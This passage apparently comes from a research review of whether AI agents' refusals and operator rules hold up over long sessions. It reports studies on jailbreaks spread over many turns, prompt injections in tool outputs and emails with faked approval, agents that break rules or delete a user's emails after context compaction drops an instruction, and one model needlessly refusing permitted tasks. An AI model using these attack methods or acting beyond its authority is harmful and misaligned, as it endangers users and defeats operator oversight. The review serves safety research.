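Like re-injection, the fake zoom puts the original picture back into the context close to the final answer, but without repeating the question. Failures were no less frequent than with the real zoom, although under the dilution explanation, showing the picture again should help, since much of the harm in these benchmarks is visible only there. If re-injection works by repeating something, the repeated question may matter more than the repeated picture, or the picture may need to come from the user instead of a tool.

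### Research agents that work with text

Web research agents also receive the request first and many search results after it. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) sent plainly harmful questions to several models, first directly and then through a program that uses the model to plan the research, search the web and write a report. For QwQ-32B, the share of responses without a standard refusal phrase rose from 7% to 49%.

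The size of the increase can depend heavily on the measure. When another model judged whether each response was a refusal, QwQ-32B's failures rose from 0% to 42%, similar to the rise found by counting refusal phrases. Qwen2.5-72B's failures rose from 16% to 77% by phrase counting, but only from 1% to 10% by the model's judgments. Phrase counting can miss refusals because a long report can decline to give harmful help without using any of the expected phrases.

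Much of the loss that a long trajectory seems to cause may come from assigning the model a task worded differently from the harmful question, so accumulated search results may not be the main cause here either. Chen and colleagues found that about 10% of harmful questions got past the model when asked directly. Adding a role description, such as planner or writing assistant, raised this to between 13% and 22%. When they instead assigned the model the task that the role would perform for the harmful question, the rate rose to between 51% and 76%, depending on the role, compared with 49% for the complete agent.

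### The same kind of tool before the request

Tool outputs don't seem to weaken refusals when they come before a harmful request. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models solve a harmless visual puzzle with an image tool, then gave them a harmful request from MM-SafetyBench, which Takehi and colleagues also used. Attack success fell in all seven models. The smallest drop was from 41.6% to 34.7% for Llama-4-Scout, and the largest was from 45.0% to 21.8% for Gemma-3-12B.

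Both teams tested the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on this benchmark, with opposite results:

| Study | When the model used tools | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | After the harmful request | 28.7% | 34.1% |
| Tian and colleagues | Before the harmful request | 36.1% | 23.8% |

Tian and colleagues sampled only 202 requests and used a different judge, so the baselines differ and the sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable. But those differences alone can't explain such a large change in direction, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that agents became safer after completing ordinary tasks.

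The contents of the returned picture mattered little in this order too. Attack success stayed between 24.8% and 26.2% with a harmless picture, an unsafe-looking one or visual noise in its place. When the earlier exchange was text alone, attack success was 38.1% or 35.6%, close to the level without any earlier exchange. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that text-only replies to earlier tasks often made agents much safer. The reason for the difference isn't clear, because the two experiments used different models and different kinds of history.

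Tool outputs in the context are therefore not enough to weaken a refusal. The results may differ because of whether the outputs came before or after the harmful request, but the tool calls also served different purposes. In Tian and colleagues' test, the model used its tool for a harmless puzzle unrelated to the later request. In Takehi and colleagues' test, the model used its tools to work on the harmful request, so every output was about that request and the model had already begun to help.

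Re-injection moves the question to the end but leaves the earlier work on the harmful request in place. Failures then remained at about 35%, above the 32.3% without tools, whereas a harmless puzzle brought them well below that baseline. The reason may be that work already done on a harmful request continues to weaken refusals even after the request is repeated. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same harmful request after two histories with equally long tool outputs, one from an innocent task and one from work on the request.

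## Do prohibitions stated at the start still hold many steps later?

Refusals that a model learned in training carry over to every session, but an operator's own rules, such as the letting agency's ban on its agent sending bank details to contractors, exist only as text in the context. The agent might stop following such a rule while the text is still there, or the surrounding program might remove the text when it shortens the context.

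### Eight rules over 25 turns

In March and April 2026, Gamage ran 4,416 trials with 12 models to see whether agents stop following rules that remain in the context. Each agent investigated a simulated failure of a web application. The policy file it read at turn 2 contained three "always" rules about what every response must include and five "never" rules about what no response may include. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against each rule.

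Mistral Large 3 showed the clearest decline. These are the percentages of its summaries that followed each rule:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always end with an audit tag | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Never use bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| Never use code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
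| Never use headers | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| Never use the word "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Never use the first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |

Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less at later turns but keep following requirements. In Mistral, most of the decline comes from two of the five prohibitions, those on bullet points and code blocks, both of which suit a detailed technical summary. Gamage rates the bullet-point rule and the incident-number rule as equally difficult, but Mistral already broke the first in 27% of runs at turn 5 and never broke the second. Some of the gap between prohibitions and requirements could therefore still come from differences in how hard the rules are to follow.

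Only three other models have results for each rule:

- **Qwen 3.5** followed the bullet-point rule in 60% of runs at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25. It also followed one of the "always" rules, the audit tag, less than half the time at every depth.
- **Nemotron 120B** showed no steady decline on bullet points, and it followed all three "always" rules more often at turn 25 than at turn 5.
- **Gemma 4 31B** broke the bullet-point rule in only 2 of 363 runs and followed every other rule throughout.

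For the remaining eight models, the data show only whether an agent broke any rule, not whether prohibitions failed more than requirements. Llama 3.3 70B broke at least one rule in 3% of runs at turn 5 and 47% at turn 25, while GPT-4o mini did so in every run at every depth.

### Safe Turn Depth

Gamage condenses the decline into a single number, Safe Turn Depth (STD), which is the turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%. Because the experiment covers only six depths, the formula draws a straight line between neighboring ones:

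STD = t₁ + (c₁ − 0.5) / (c₁ − c₂) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ is the last tested turn with compliance above 50%, t₂ is the next tested turn, and c₁ and c₂ are the compliance rates at those turns. Mistral followed the bullet-point rule in 53% of runs at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13, which gives

STD = 10 + (0.53 − 0.50) / (0.53 − 0.37) × 3 ≈ 10.6

The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 16.7, more than half of the tested range.

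Calling a depth "safe" is generous when the agent breaks the rule half the time there. If an operator needed 95% compliance, Mistral would already fall short at turn 5. The values for other models are also hard to use. The measure is defined for runs with 20 extra tool descriptions in the context, but Qwen's value of 7.1 can be derived only from the runs without them. With the extra descriptions, Qwen followed the rule in at most 13% of runs at any depth. Nemotron's value is "more than 25", although it followed the rule less than half the time at every depth with the extra descriptions.

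### Why compliance fell

As an explanation, Gamage hypothesizes that the policy file receives less of the model's attention as the context grows. The experiment didn't measure attention because the commercial services that ran the models don't reveal it.

The experiment does provide indirect evidence. Some runs had no extra tool descriptions, and others had 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens. Two models also had runs with 20 neutral descriptions of monitoring tools instead. Across 4,004 runs, the number of tokens in the context predicted broken rules and the turn number did not, which suggests that length matters. But the neutral descriptions led to fewer broken rules than the cloud ones, even though each was slightly longer. Gamage calculates that content rather than length accounts for 62% of the increase in broken rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash and all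 of it for Llama 3.3 70B.

These findings may not conflict. Many of the 4,004 runs must have used the cloud tools, and those runs had both longer contexts and different content, so the effect of length in the statistical model could have come from the content instead.

Neither length nor content explains Mistral's results well. These are the percentages of its summaries that followed the bullet-point rule:

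| | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra tools | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| 20 cloud tools | 50 | 53 | 37 | 43 | 33 | 20 |

From turn 10 on, the cloud tools made no consistent difference. Each figure comes from 30 runs, so even the gap at turn 5 could be chance. Tool descriptions usually come before the conversation, so they can lengthen the context without adding text between the policy file and the response. Each new turn adds text between them, including another of the agent's own responses.

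The agent could also be copying those responses. Once it has used bullet points, they stay in the context as an example, and every response that begins with "STATUS:" makes the next one more likely to do so. Gamage can't separate copying from a loss of attention, and suggests replacing the agent's earlier responses with ones that follow every rule. If compliance then stayed high at turn 25, copying would be the better explanation.

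### From bullet points to bank details

None of the eight rules concerns harm. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never disclose internal hostnames", since each forbids something the model would otherwise do and neither comes from safety training. But a model may have learned in training to be careful with confidential information, and it has no similar training against bullet points. The experiment didn't test whether rules about confidential information lose their effect at the same rate.

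The abstract also describes the rules as system-prompt instructions, but in the experiment the user asked the agent to read them from a file and acknowledge them. The system prompt contained none of the rules. Models may give a file less authority than a system prompt, so the results don't show how quickly agents would stop following rules in a system prompt.

Newer models seem better at continuing to follow a rule when the user states it directly. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a lasting instruction in chat, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and continued the conversation without repeating it. On average, 90.9% of responses at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12 followed the instruction and answered the current question. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than the others, falling from 64% to 54%. In another test of the other six models,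 compliance was 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50.

Zhu and Yuan also copied each conversation in which a model had failed to follow an instruction and, in the copy, asked the model to restate that instruction. The model could do so in 70 of 79 cases. At turn 50, the six models could restate every instruction involving a number but followed only 79% of them, and all the failures came from miscounting. A broken rule late in a session is therefore weak evidence that the model has forgotten the rule.

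An agent may also break a rule because it is trying hard to finish. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents long tasks that could be completed only by breaking a documented rule. Making the agents more persistent raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. The rate returned to roughly its original level only when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next.

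### What builders of agents report

Developers of coding agents describe something similar to Gamage's result, but with a different kind of rule. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, Bui (2026) gives the example of an agent instructed to run tests after every edit. The agent runs them for the first few turns, then stops after about 20 tool calls, although the instruction is still in its system prompt. Bui reports seeing such failures consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls, but gives no figures.

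A rule to run tests is an "always" rule, the kind that Gamage found to persist. But the "always" rules in that experiment required only a short phrase in each response, whereas running tests takes extra work. The effort needed to follow a rule may therefore matter as much as whether the rule requires or forbids something.

Other builders share this concern but don't measure the effect. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *@Skills*, use the term "distance decay" for the weakening influence of instructions at the top of a context. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm that is told to avoid an obstacle but may not get close to it until tens of thousands of tokens later. Both papers cite earlier research for the effect, so they show that developers take the problem seriously but add little independent evidence of it.

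### An instruction lost from an inbox

A rule can also disappear from the context. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She recalls adding "don't action until I tell you to" in her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which a summary replaces older parts of the context, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process. It began deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

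Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* lists only an attempt to delete emails. Yue's own explanation accounts for the first deletions, but not for why the agent continued after she sent several new messages telling it to stop.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterward, a scripted message told it to continue but gave no permission to delete anything, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. The agent received that message only after compaction, so the message could account for some of the difference.

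Comparing the summaries gives better evidence. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary left out the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it.

### How often summaries drop rules

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions like Yue's into contexts that were mostly about 100,000 tokens long. The methods they tested kept only 17% of the instructions on average. Some of the contexts consisted of more than 100 separate chats joined together, and a summarizer could reasonably treat an instruction from the first chat as expired. But retention was also very low in research sessions that the team had not joined together. Retention was higher in shorter contexts, at about 90% in one set of 10,000-token contexts.

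Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested more capable models on longer tasks. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a program but could not copy the original, use the internet or base its code on the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary drew on the previous one, so later summaries could not recover a lost rule. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

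In these runs, the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so rules missing from a summary didn't start the cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

Summaries of real coding sessions kept much more. Salle and colleagues identified 269 user instructions in 44 sessions, and 81% survived the next summary. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of the prohibitions, which covered what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, which often doesn't include the limits on how to do it.

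### After the rule is gone

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, measured what happens when a summary used to shorten an agent's context omits a rule. In one scenario, an agent could prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software but needed approval before restoring it. Across four such scenarios and five models, agents broke the rule in 87 of 100 runs when the summary left out the limits on their authority and in none when it kept them.

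The researchers deliberately removed the limits, so the 87% measures the effect of losing a rule rather than how often agents lose one. These failures also differ from a weakened refusal because the agent can no longer see that it needs approval and may have no other reason to stop.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested two kinds of rules. Company rules forbade ordinary actions, such as emailing someone outside the company. The other rules forbade actions that many models learn in training to refuse, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Seven models broke none of them while the rules were in the context. After compaction, the models broke the company rules in 50% of runs and the others in 6%. Models can still refuse the second kind of action after a summary omits the rule, because they learned that refusal in training.

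Chen also checked whether context length alone could explain the violations. GLM-5.1 followed the rules in every run with an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, but broke them in 60% of runs with a summary that omitted the rules. Restoring the rules to the same summary brought violations back to zero. The uncompressed context was much shorter than the 35,000 tokens that Gamage's longest runs reached, so the result doesn't rule out that rules lose their effect in longer contexts.

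Whether a rule still holds after compaction can depend on where the operator puts it. Compaction caused no additional violations when Chen put the rule in a system message that the program preserved, but it raised violations by 50 percentage points when Yue put the rule in a user's message.

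## What happens when the harmful aim enters midway, in steps or inside a tool output?

A session can turn harmful partway through even when every rule stays in place. The letting agency's manager might begin with ordinary rent questions and work toward the tenants' bank details, offering a new justification each time the agent declines. Or the manager might make only harmless requests, but an email in the search results tells the agent to send those details to a stranger. Length need not be the cause of either failure, even though the agent may have read a lot by then. A persistent user adds new arguments as well as more text, and a planted instruction can succeed because it looks like part of the job.

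### When the user keeps asking

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in 35 scenarios from areas such as finance, customer service and software operations. In many of the attacks, another model plays a user with a hidden harmful goal. It typically starts with legitimate requests, moves toward something the scenario's policy forbids and, if refused, asks again with a different justification. Sessions average 14.7 turns. The researchers check tool calls and their effects on the simulated environment, so an agent that shares a confidential file fails even if its written answer sounds cautious.

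To measure whether refusals last, they use the post-refusal failure rate:

PFR = (sessions in which the agent refuses, then later complies) / (sessions in which it first refuses)

These are the results for six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Refused at first | Refused, then complied | Post-refusal failure rate | All unsafe sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
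| Llama-3.3-70B | 74 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 15 | 27 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36 | 17 | 47 | 41 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20 | 12 | 60 | 58 |

The top two rows can't be entirely right. Sessions that fail after a refusal are a subset of all unsafe sessions, but for GPT-5.6 Sol they are listed as 4% of attacks and all unsafe sessions as only 2%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and two other GPT-5.6 models have the same problem. If the totals are correct, the post-refusal failure rate is at most about 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Errors of that size are too small to explain the contrast with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3.

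Models with high rates of abandoned refusals also differ in how often their unsafe sessions began with a refusal. Mistral Large 3 abandoned 60% of its refusals, but it refused so rarely that most of its unsafe sessions began without one. About two-thirds of GPT-4o's unsafe sessions began with a refusal, so a test that stopped at the first answer would have counted most of them as safe.

Frequent refusals did not protect an agent either. Claude Haiku 4.5 needlessly refused 30% of permitted tasks and still carried out the forbidden action in 41% of attacks.

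### More turns or more attempts

Asif and colleagues also limited how many turns each session could last. The share of attacks that ended in an unsafe action rose with the limit in every model:

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 |

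Each extra turn gives the user another chance to ask, so this apparent erosion could occur even if refusals never weakened. An agent with a fixed 12% chance of giving in on each turn would fail in 12% of one-turn sessions, 40% of four-turn sessions and 64% of eight-turn sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 12% but reached only 24% at four turns and 33% at eight, a slower rise than a constant risk would predict. That doesn't prove that its refusals held firm, because some scenarios are harder to attack than others and the user spends some turns on harmless requests. But these figures give no evidence that refusals weaken as the context grows.

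The researchers also plotted the timing of 16 failures. None occurred in the first four turns, and half had occurred by turn 11. The test's design accounts for some of that delay, since the attacks usually open with legitimate requests.

An attacker can also succeed by starting over instead of continuing a session. When the researchers ran each combination of scenario and attack ten times, the share of combinations with at least one unsafe session rose from 42% after one run to 75% after ten for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 3% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each run was separate, so context didn't accumulate from one to the next.

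What the user says also matters. In one comparison, when the simulated user couldn't see the agent's replies and so couldn't tailor the next message to a refusal, the unsafe share fell from 4% to 1% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 22% to 11% for GPT-4o, and from 58% to 37% for Mistral Large 3. If the two kinds of session were similar in length, the difference comes from persuasion. To find an effect of length, researchers would need to insert ordinary tasks between a refusal and the next attempt while keeping the attempt the same.

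### Harmful aims divided into steps

A user can also avoid a refusal by never stating the whole aim. Asif and colleagues sorted their attacks into five groups, and the group that combined several tool actions succeeded most often against every model. These attacks worked 28% of the time against GPT-4o and 48% against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 20% and 39% for gradual persuasion. The groups used different scenarios, so the gap only suggests that combining tool actions is more effective.

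In *Helpful to a Fault*, Tarun, Mandal and colleagues applied this idea to AgentHarm, which normally delivers each harmful task in a single message. Their system, STING, uses one model to invent a persona and a multi-phase plan, and another to work through the plan, adapting to the agent's replies. Judges then decide whether the agent refused, partly completed or fully completed the task. AgentHarm scores rose substantially for every model they tested. Because STING changes the number of messages, their wording and the amount of harm visible in each, the increase can't be attributed to length.

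A second result also suggests that a long exchange alone isn't enough to wear down a refusal: multi-turn attacks designed for chatbots transferred poorly to agents. Tarun and colleagues also measure how quickly an attack makes an agent fail. This is more informative than a single success rate because it distinguishes an agent that fails immediately from one that resists many attempts. Lower-resource languages, which have less training text, didn't consistently make agents fail faster.

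Coding assistants can likewise refuse a harmful request in chat but produce the same material when the work is spread across ordinary programming steps.

Developers have begun to train and test their own models on multi-turn exchanges. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's first open-weight model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones in a conversational test. Both figures are averages across turns, so they can hide a decline. A model that refused 98% of harmful requests on the first turn and 80% on the last could have nearly the same average as one that refused 89% throughout.

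Reflection AI also trained Beam to refuse the next harmful request in conversations whose earlier turns already contained harmful material. This addresses the worry that a model that has started to help will keep helping.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines attacks by users and attacks through the environment in one benchmark, with 644 test cases in 28 environments. Its five attack types include gradually changing the agent's goal, chaining tools together and planting false entries in the agent's memory. Agents remained highly susceptible, and defenses built for single exchanges did not reliably protect them. These attacks are "long-horizon" because they unfold over many steps, but they can succeed even if the length of the context hasn't weakened the agent's refusals.

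### Who is speaking

When an instruction arrives in a tool output, the agent needs to consider who wrote it as well as whether it is harmful. Suppose the letting agency's manager asks the agent to forward the rent ledger to an accountant, which is an ordinary request. If the same sentence appears in an email from a tenant, the agent should treat it as something the tenant wrote, not as an instruction to follow, and continue with the manager's task. Safety training that teaches a model to recognize harmful requests isn't enough here, because the sentence itself is harmless.

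The usual answer is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by priority when they conflict. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which system instructions take precedence over the user's, and the user's over those in third-party content such as web pages, emails and tool results. Third-party content can still supply facts and guidance for the task, but it can't authorize the agent to depart from what the user and the system prompt asked for.

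Models do treat the same words differently depending on where they come from. Hajizadeh (2026), in *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RETROCOT)*, took 50 harmful requests and disguised them as analysis tasks. She delivered each one either as a user message or as a simulated tool result, and counted an attack as successful only if two judge models both found the response harmful:

| Model | Plain request from user | Disguised request from user | Same disguised text from a tool |
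|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 58% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 52% | 26% |

Disguise explains the rise from the first column to the second. The fall from the second to the third suggests that the models gave less authority to the tool's text. It doesn't show that they recognized harm better, because a model that ignored the text entirely would also count as safe. The fall is also consistent with the earlier evidence that tools weaken refusals. In those experiments the user made the harmful request and the tools provided a way to carry it out, whereas here the request was in the tool result.

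The study used only 50 requests and two older models, so the size of the fall is uncertain. For GPT-4o, the 95% confidence intervals are 44% to 71% for the user's version and 11% to 33% for the tool's, so the direction is clear for that model. Newer GPT-5 models refused all the disguised requests from the user, but Hajizadeh didn't test them with the tool version.

### Permission that nobody gave

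A strict hierarchy is harder to follow because tool outputs can contain information that bears on permission. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the approval is real, but not if the sender invented it. Ignoring everything in emails would protect against false claims of approval but would also block true ones.

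They turn this into an impossibility argument. An agent may face two situations that look identical even after it has made every check available to it. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has faked the evidence. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it must act with the same probability, p, in both. It then carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p, so lowering one error raises the other by the same amount.

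The argument depends on such pairs existing. Many of them disappear if the agent can ask the user or verify who sent a message, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't establish how common the pairs are. The argument doesn't involve the length of the context, so an agent could face the problem on its first email.

In experiments on confused authority, Llama-3.3-70B received pairs of emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed that the assistant had authority to reply. The user had asked it just to read or summarize them. The model still sent an email in 54.0% of cases with the claim and 49.8% without it, so the false claim added about 4 points to an already high rate. A version of Llama trained to resist prompt injections sent emails even more often, in 88.2% of cases with the claim and 85.1% without it.

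The original emails rarely fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6, which sent a reply in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had an attacking model write new emails for 150 scenarios and revise them in response to feedback. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, most often by making it appear that the user had already given permission. In one example, the agent flagged a claim of authorization as coming from a third party, then accepted a revised version as the user's own statement. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases, so these failures didn't require a long session.

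An agent can treat permission for one request as permission for another, even without an attacker. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked for an internal job, which the user had authorized, and a message to an outsider, which the user had not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external communication needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. The initial failures occurred in a two-message thread, where the user had said what was allowed but had not stated the limits.

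### Injections that resemble the task

Recent models resist planted instructions well when those instructions have nothing to do with the user's request. Gong and colleagues tested whether the same models resist instructions that change only a detail of the job, such as the date of a payment. For each legitimate task, a model generated wrong or harmful outcomes that kept much of the correct one. The researchers then compared these with the standard attacks in AgentDojo, where the injection typically asks for something unrelated. The table gives the percentage of test positions at which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

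| Model | Standard attack | Related but wrong | Related and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 16.4 | 8.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4 | 27.6 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9 | 32.2 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3 | 32.4 | 5.7 |

The number of attempts and the injection point stayed the same, so the higher rates come from how closely the attack resembled the task. The exact size of the gap is less certain because the researchers scored standard attacks by the final state of the environment and most of the others by the tool call.

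Harmful changes succeeded less often than merely wrong ones in every model. This may be because the models' training against harm still works when they fail to notice that an instruction came from the wrong source. The harmful outcomes may also have been further from what the user wanted, and so easier to spot.

### Early and late injections

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested injections placed in the output of one of the first five tools in 20 office scenarios. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate fell from 60% at the first tool to zero at the fourth and fifth. If accumulating material made the agent more obedient to tool outputs, later injections should have succeeded more often.

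Most of that fall has a simple cause. Each scenario needed only three tools, and the agent often finished before it reached the injection. Counting only the runs that reached it gives a different picture:

| Tool with the injection | Followed it | Resisted it | Never reached it | Success rate among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 57% |
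| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% |

The rate in the last column still falls, whereas erosion would make it rise. But at most seven runs reached the injection at any position after the first, and those runs came from scenarios in which the agent happened to keep working. Rashidi finds no consistent trend in resistance and attributes the later drops to agents finishing early. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injection, partly because it called fewer tools.

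*VPI-Bench* (2025) also found that neither early nor late injections were consistently more effective. It tests agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, and compares injections visible in the first screenshot with those that appear later, such as in the last email of an inbox. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late injections and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to early ones. Attacks often succeeded in both positions.

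Moving an injection later usually also moves it to a different place, such as another tool's output or a different part of the screen. The change of place matters because *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) kept the planted instruction the same, varied only its place in the environment, and found that agents resisted it much better in some places than in others. A test of timing alone would keep the injection in the same tool's output and vary only the number of ordinary outputs before it. It would also need far longer sessions than Rashidi's, which allowed at most seven turns.

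### A colleague who asks for too much

The best controlled evidence on what earlier work does to a mid-session request comes from another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. In 300 scenarios, a user let the agent handle certain requests from a colleague, such as creating tasks on a project board. The colleague then asked for something outside that permission, either immediately or after one, three, five or ten permitted requests. These are the percentages of out-of-scope requests that each model carried out:

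| Model | No earlier requests | After permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2 | 24.5 |

The agents overstepped less often after a run of independent work, the opposite of what the researchers had designed the scenarios to catch. They also didn't become reluctant to act. They carried out 91.6% to 95.0% of permitted requests without the history and 93.0% to 94.0% with it.

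This resembles Sun and colleagues' finding that agents become safer after completing ordinary tasks, and extends the pattern to closed models with tools. But the two experiments measure different things. Many of the out-of-scope requests would have been fine with the user's approval, though 129 of the 300 involved destructive actions, impersonation or leaking data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the agent infers from the earlier requests what the user's permission covers. That would explain why it became more selective without becoming less useful, but it wouldn't explain the results in SODA, where the earlier tasks contained no information about permission.

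The colleague's messages also reached the agent inside the user's turns, labeled with the colleague's name, so the result may not carry over to instructions in tool outputs. The colleague also asked for the forbidden action only once. Many of the attacks in *BLINDSPOT* open with legitimate requests too, but the user can return with a new justification after each refusal. An innocent history may make an agent more careful about the next request without making it better at refusing a user who keeps arguing.

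## What changes inside the model as the context grows?

An early harmful request could stop triggering a refusal for two reasons. It might lose influence as other text accumulates, which is called context dilution. Or it might keep its influence, but in a situation where the model never learned to refuse. Measurements inside models are relevant to both explanations, and simple arithmetic shows how far dilution could go.

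### The arithmetic of attention

An attention head gives each token it can see a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into the head's weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, aᵢ is its weight and n is the number of tokens. Suppose the request for the fraudulent bank email takes 50 tokens. If all tokens have the same score, the request gets 5% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.05% in a context of 100,000.

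The request can keep its 5% if its tokens score higher than the rest. In the longer context, the necessary lead Δ satisfies

50 exp(Δ) / [50 exp(Δ) + 99,950] = 0.05

so exp(Δ) is about 105 and Δ is about 4.7. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Context in tokens | Share with equal scores | Lead needed to keep 5% | Share with a constant lead of 4.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 0 | 85% |
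| 10,000 | 0.5% | 2.35 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 4.66 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 6.96 | 0.5% |

Each time the context gets ten times longer, the necessary lead grows by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. A head whose lead stays constant therefore eventually gives the request almost no weight. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives this logarithmic requirement for a single relevant token, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives it for a group of them. The requirement comes from softmax, which gives every token some weight. The sparse alternative in the second paper can give low-scoring tokens zero weight, so the important ones need not lose weight as the context grows.

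### Why real attention is uneven

Trained heads can produce a wide range of scores. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a token assigns in Pythia-160m, a small open model. The median gap was about 2 before training and 17 to 18 in the first three layers afterward. A lead of 4.7 is well within that range, but a wide range doesn't guarantee that a harmful request gets one of the high scores.

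Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that whether attention can concentrate depends on how many tokens score close to the maximum. This matters more than the total number of tokens, so 100,000 tokens of rent figures might take less attention from the fraudulent request than 2,000 tokens of emails about bank passwords. That would fit Shah and colleagues' finding that related text weakened refusals more than unrelated text did, though they did not measure attention.

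Some tokens also attract attention without being useful. The first token in a context often acts as an "attention sink", receiving weight that an attention head doesn't need for other tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a sink taking half the attention does more damage at a million tokens than at 4,000, because the remaining half is spread over far more text.

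Despite this unevenness, the total attention to a fixed opening passage can still fall roughly as the arithmetic predicts. *LaPA²* (2025) tracked this total as models wrote and found that it fit the curve C/(t + D) well, where t is the number of tokens written, D reflects the length of the text before them, and C is a constant. Favoring the opening passage by a constant amount raises C but doesn't stop the total from falling.

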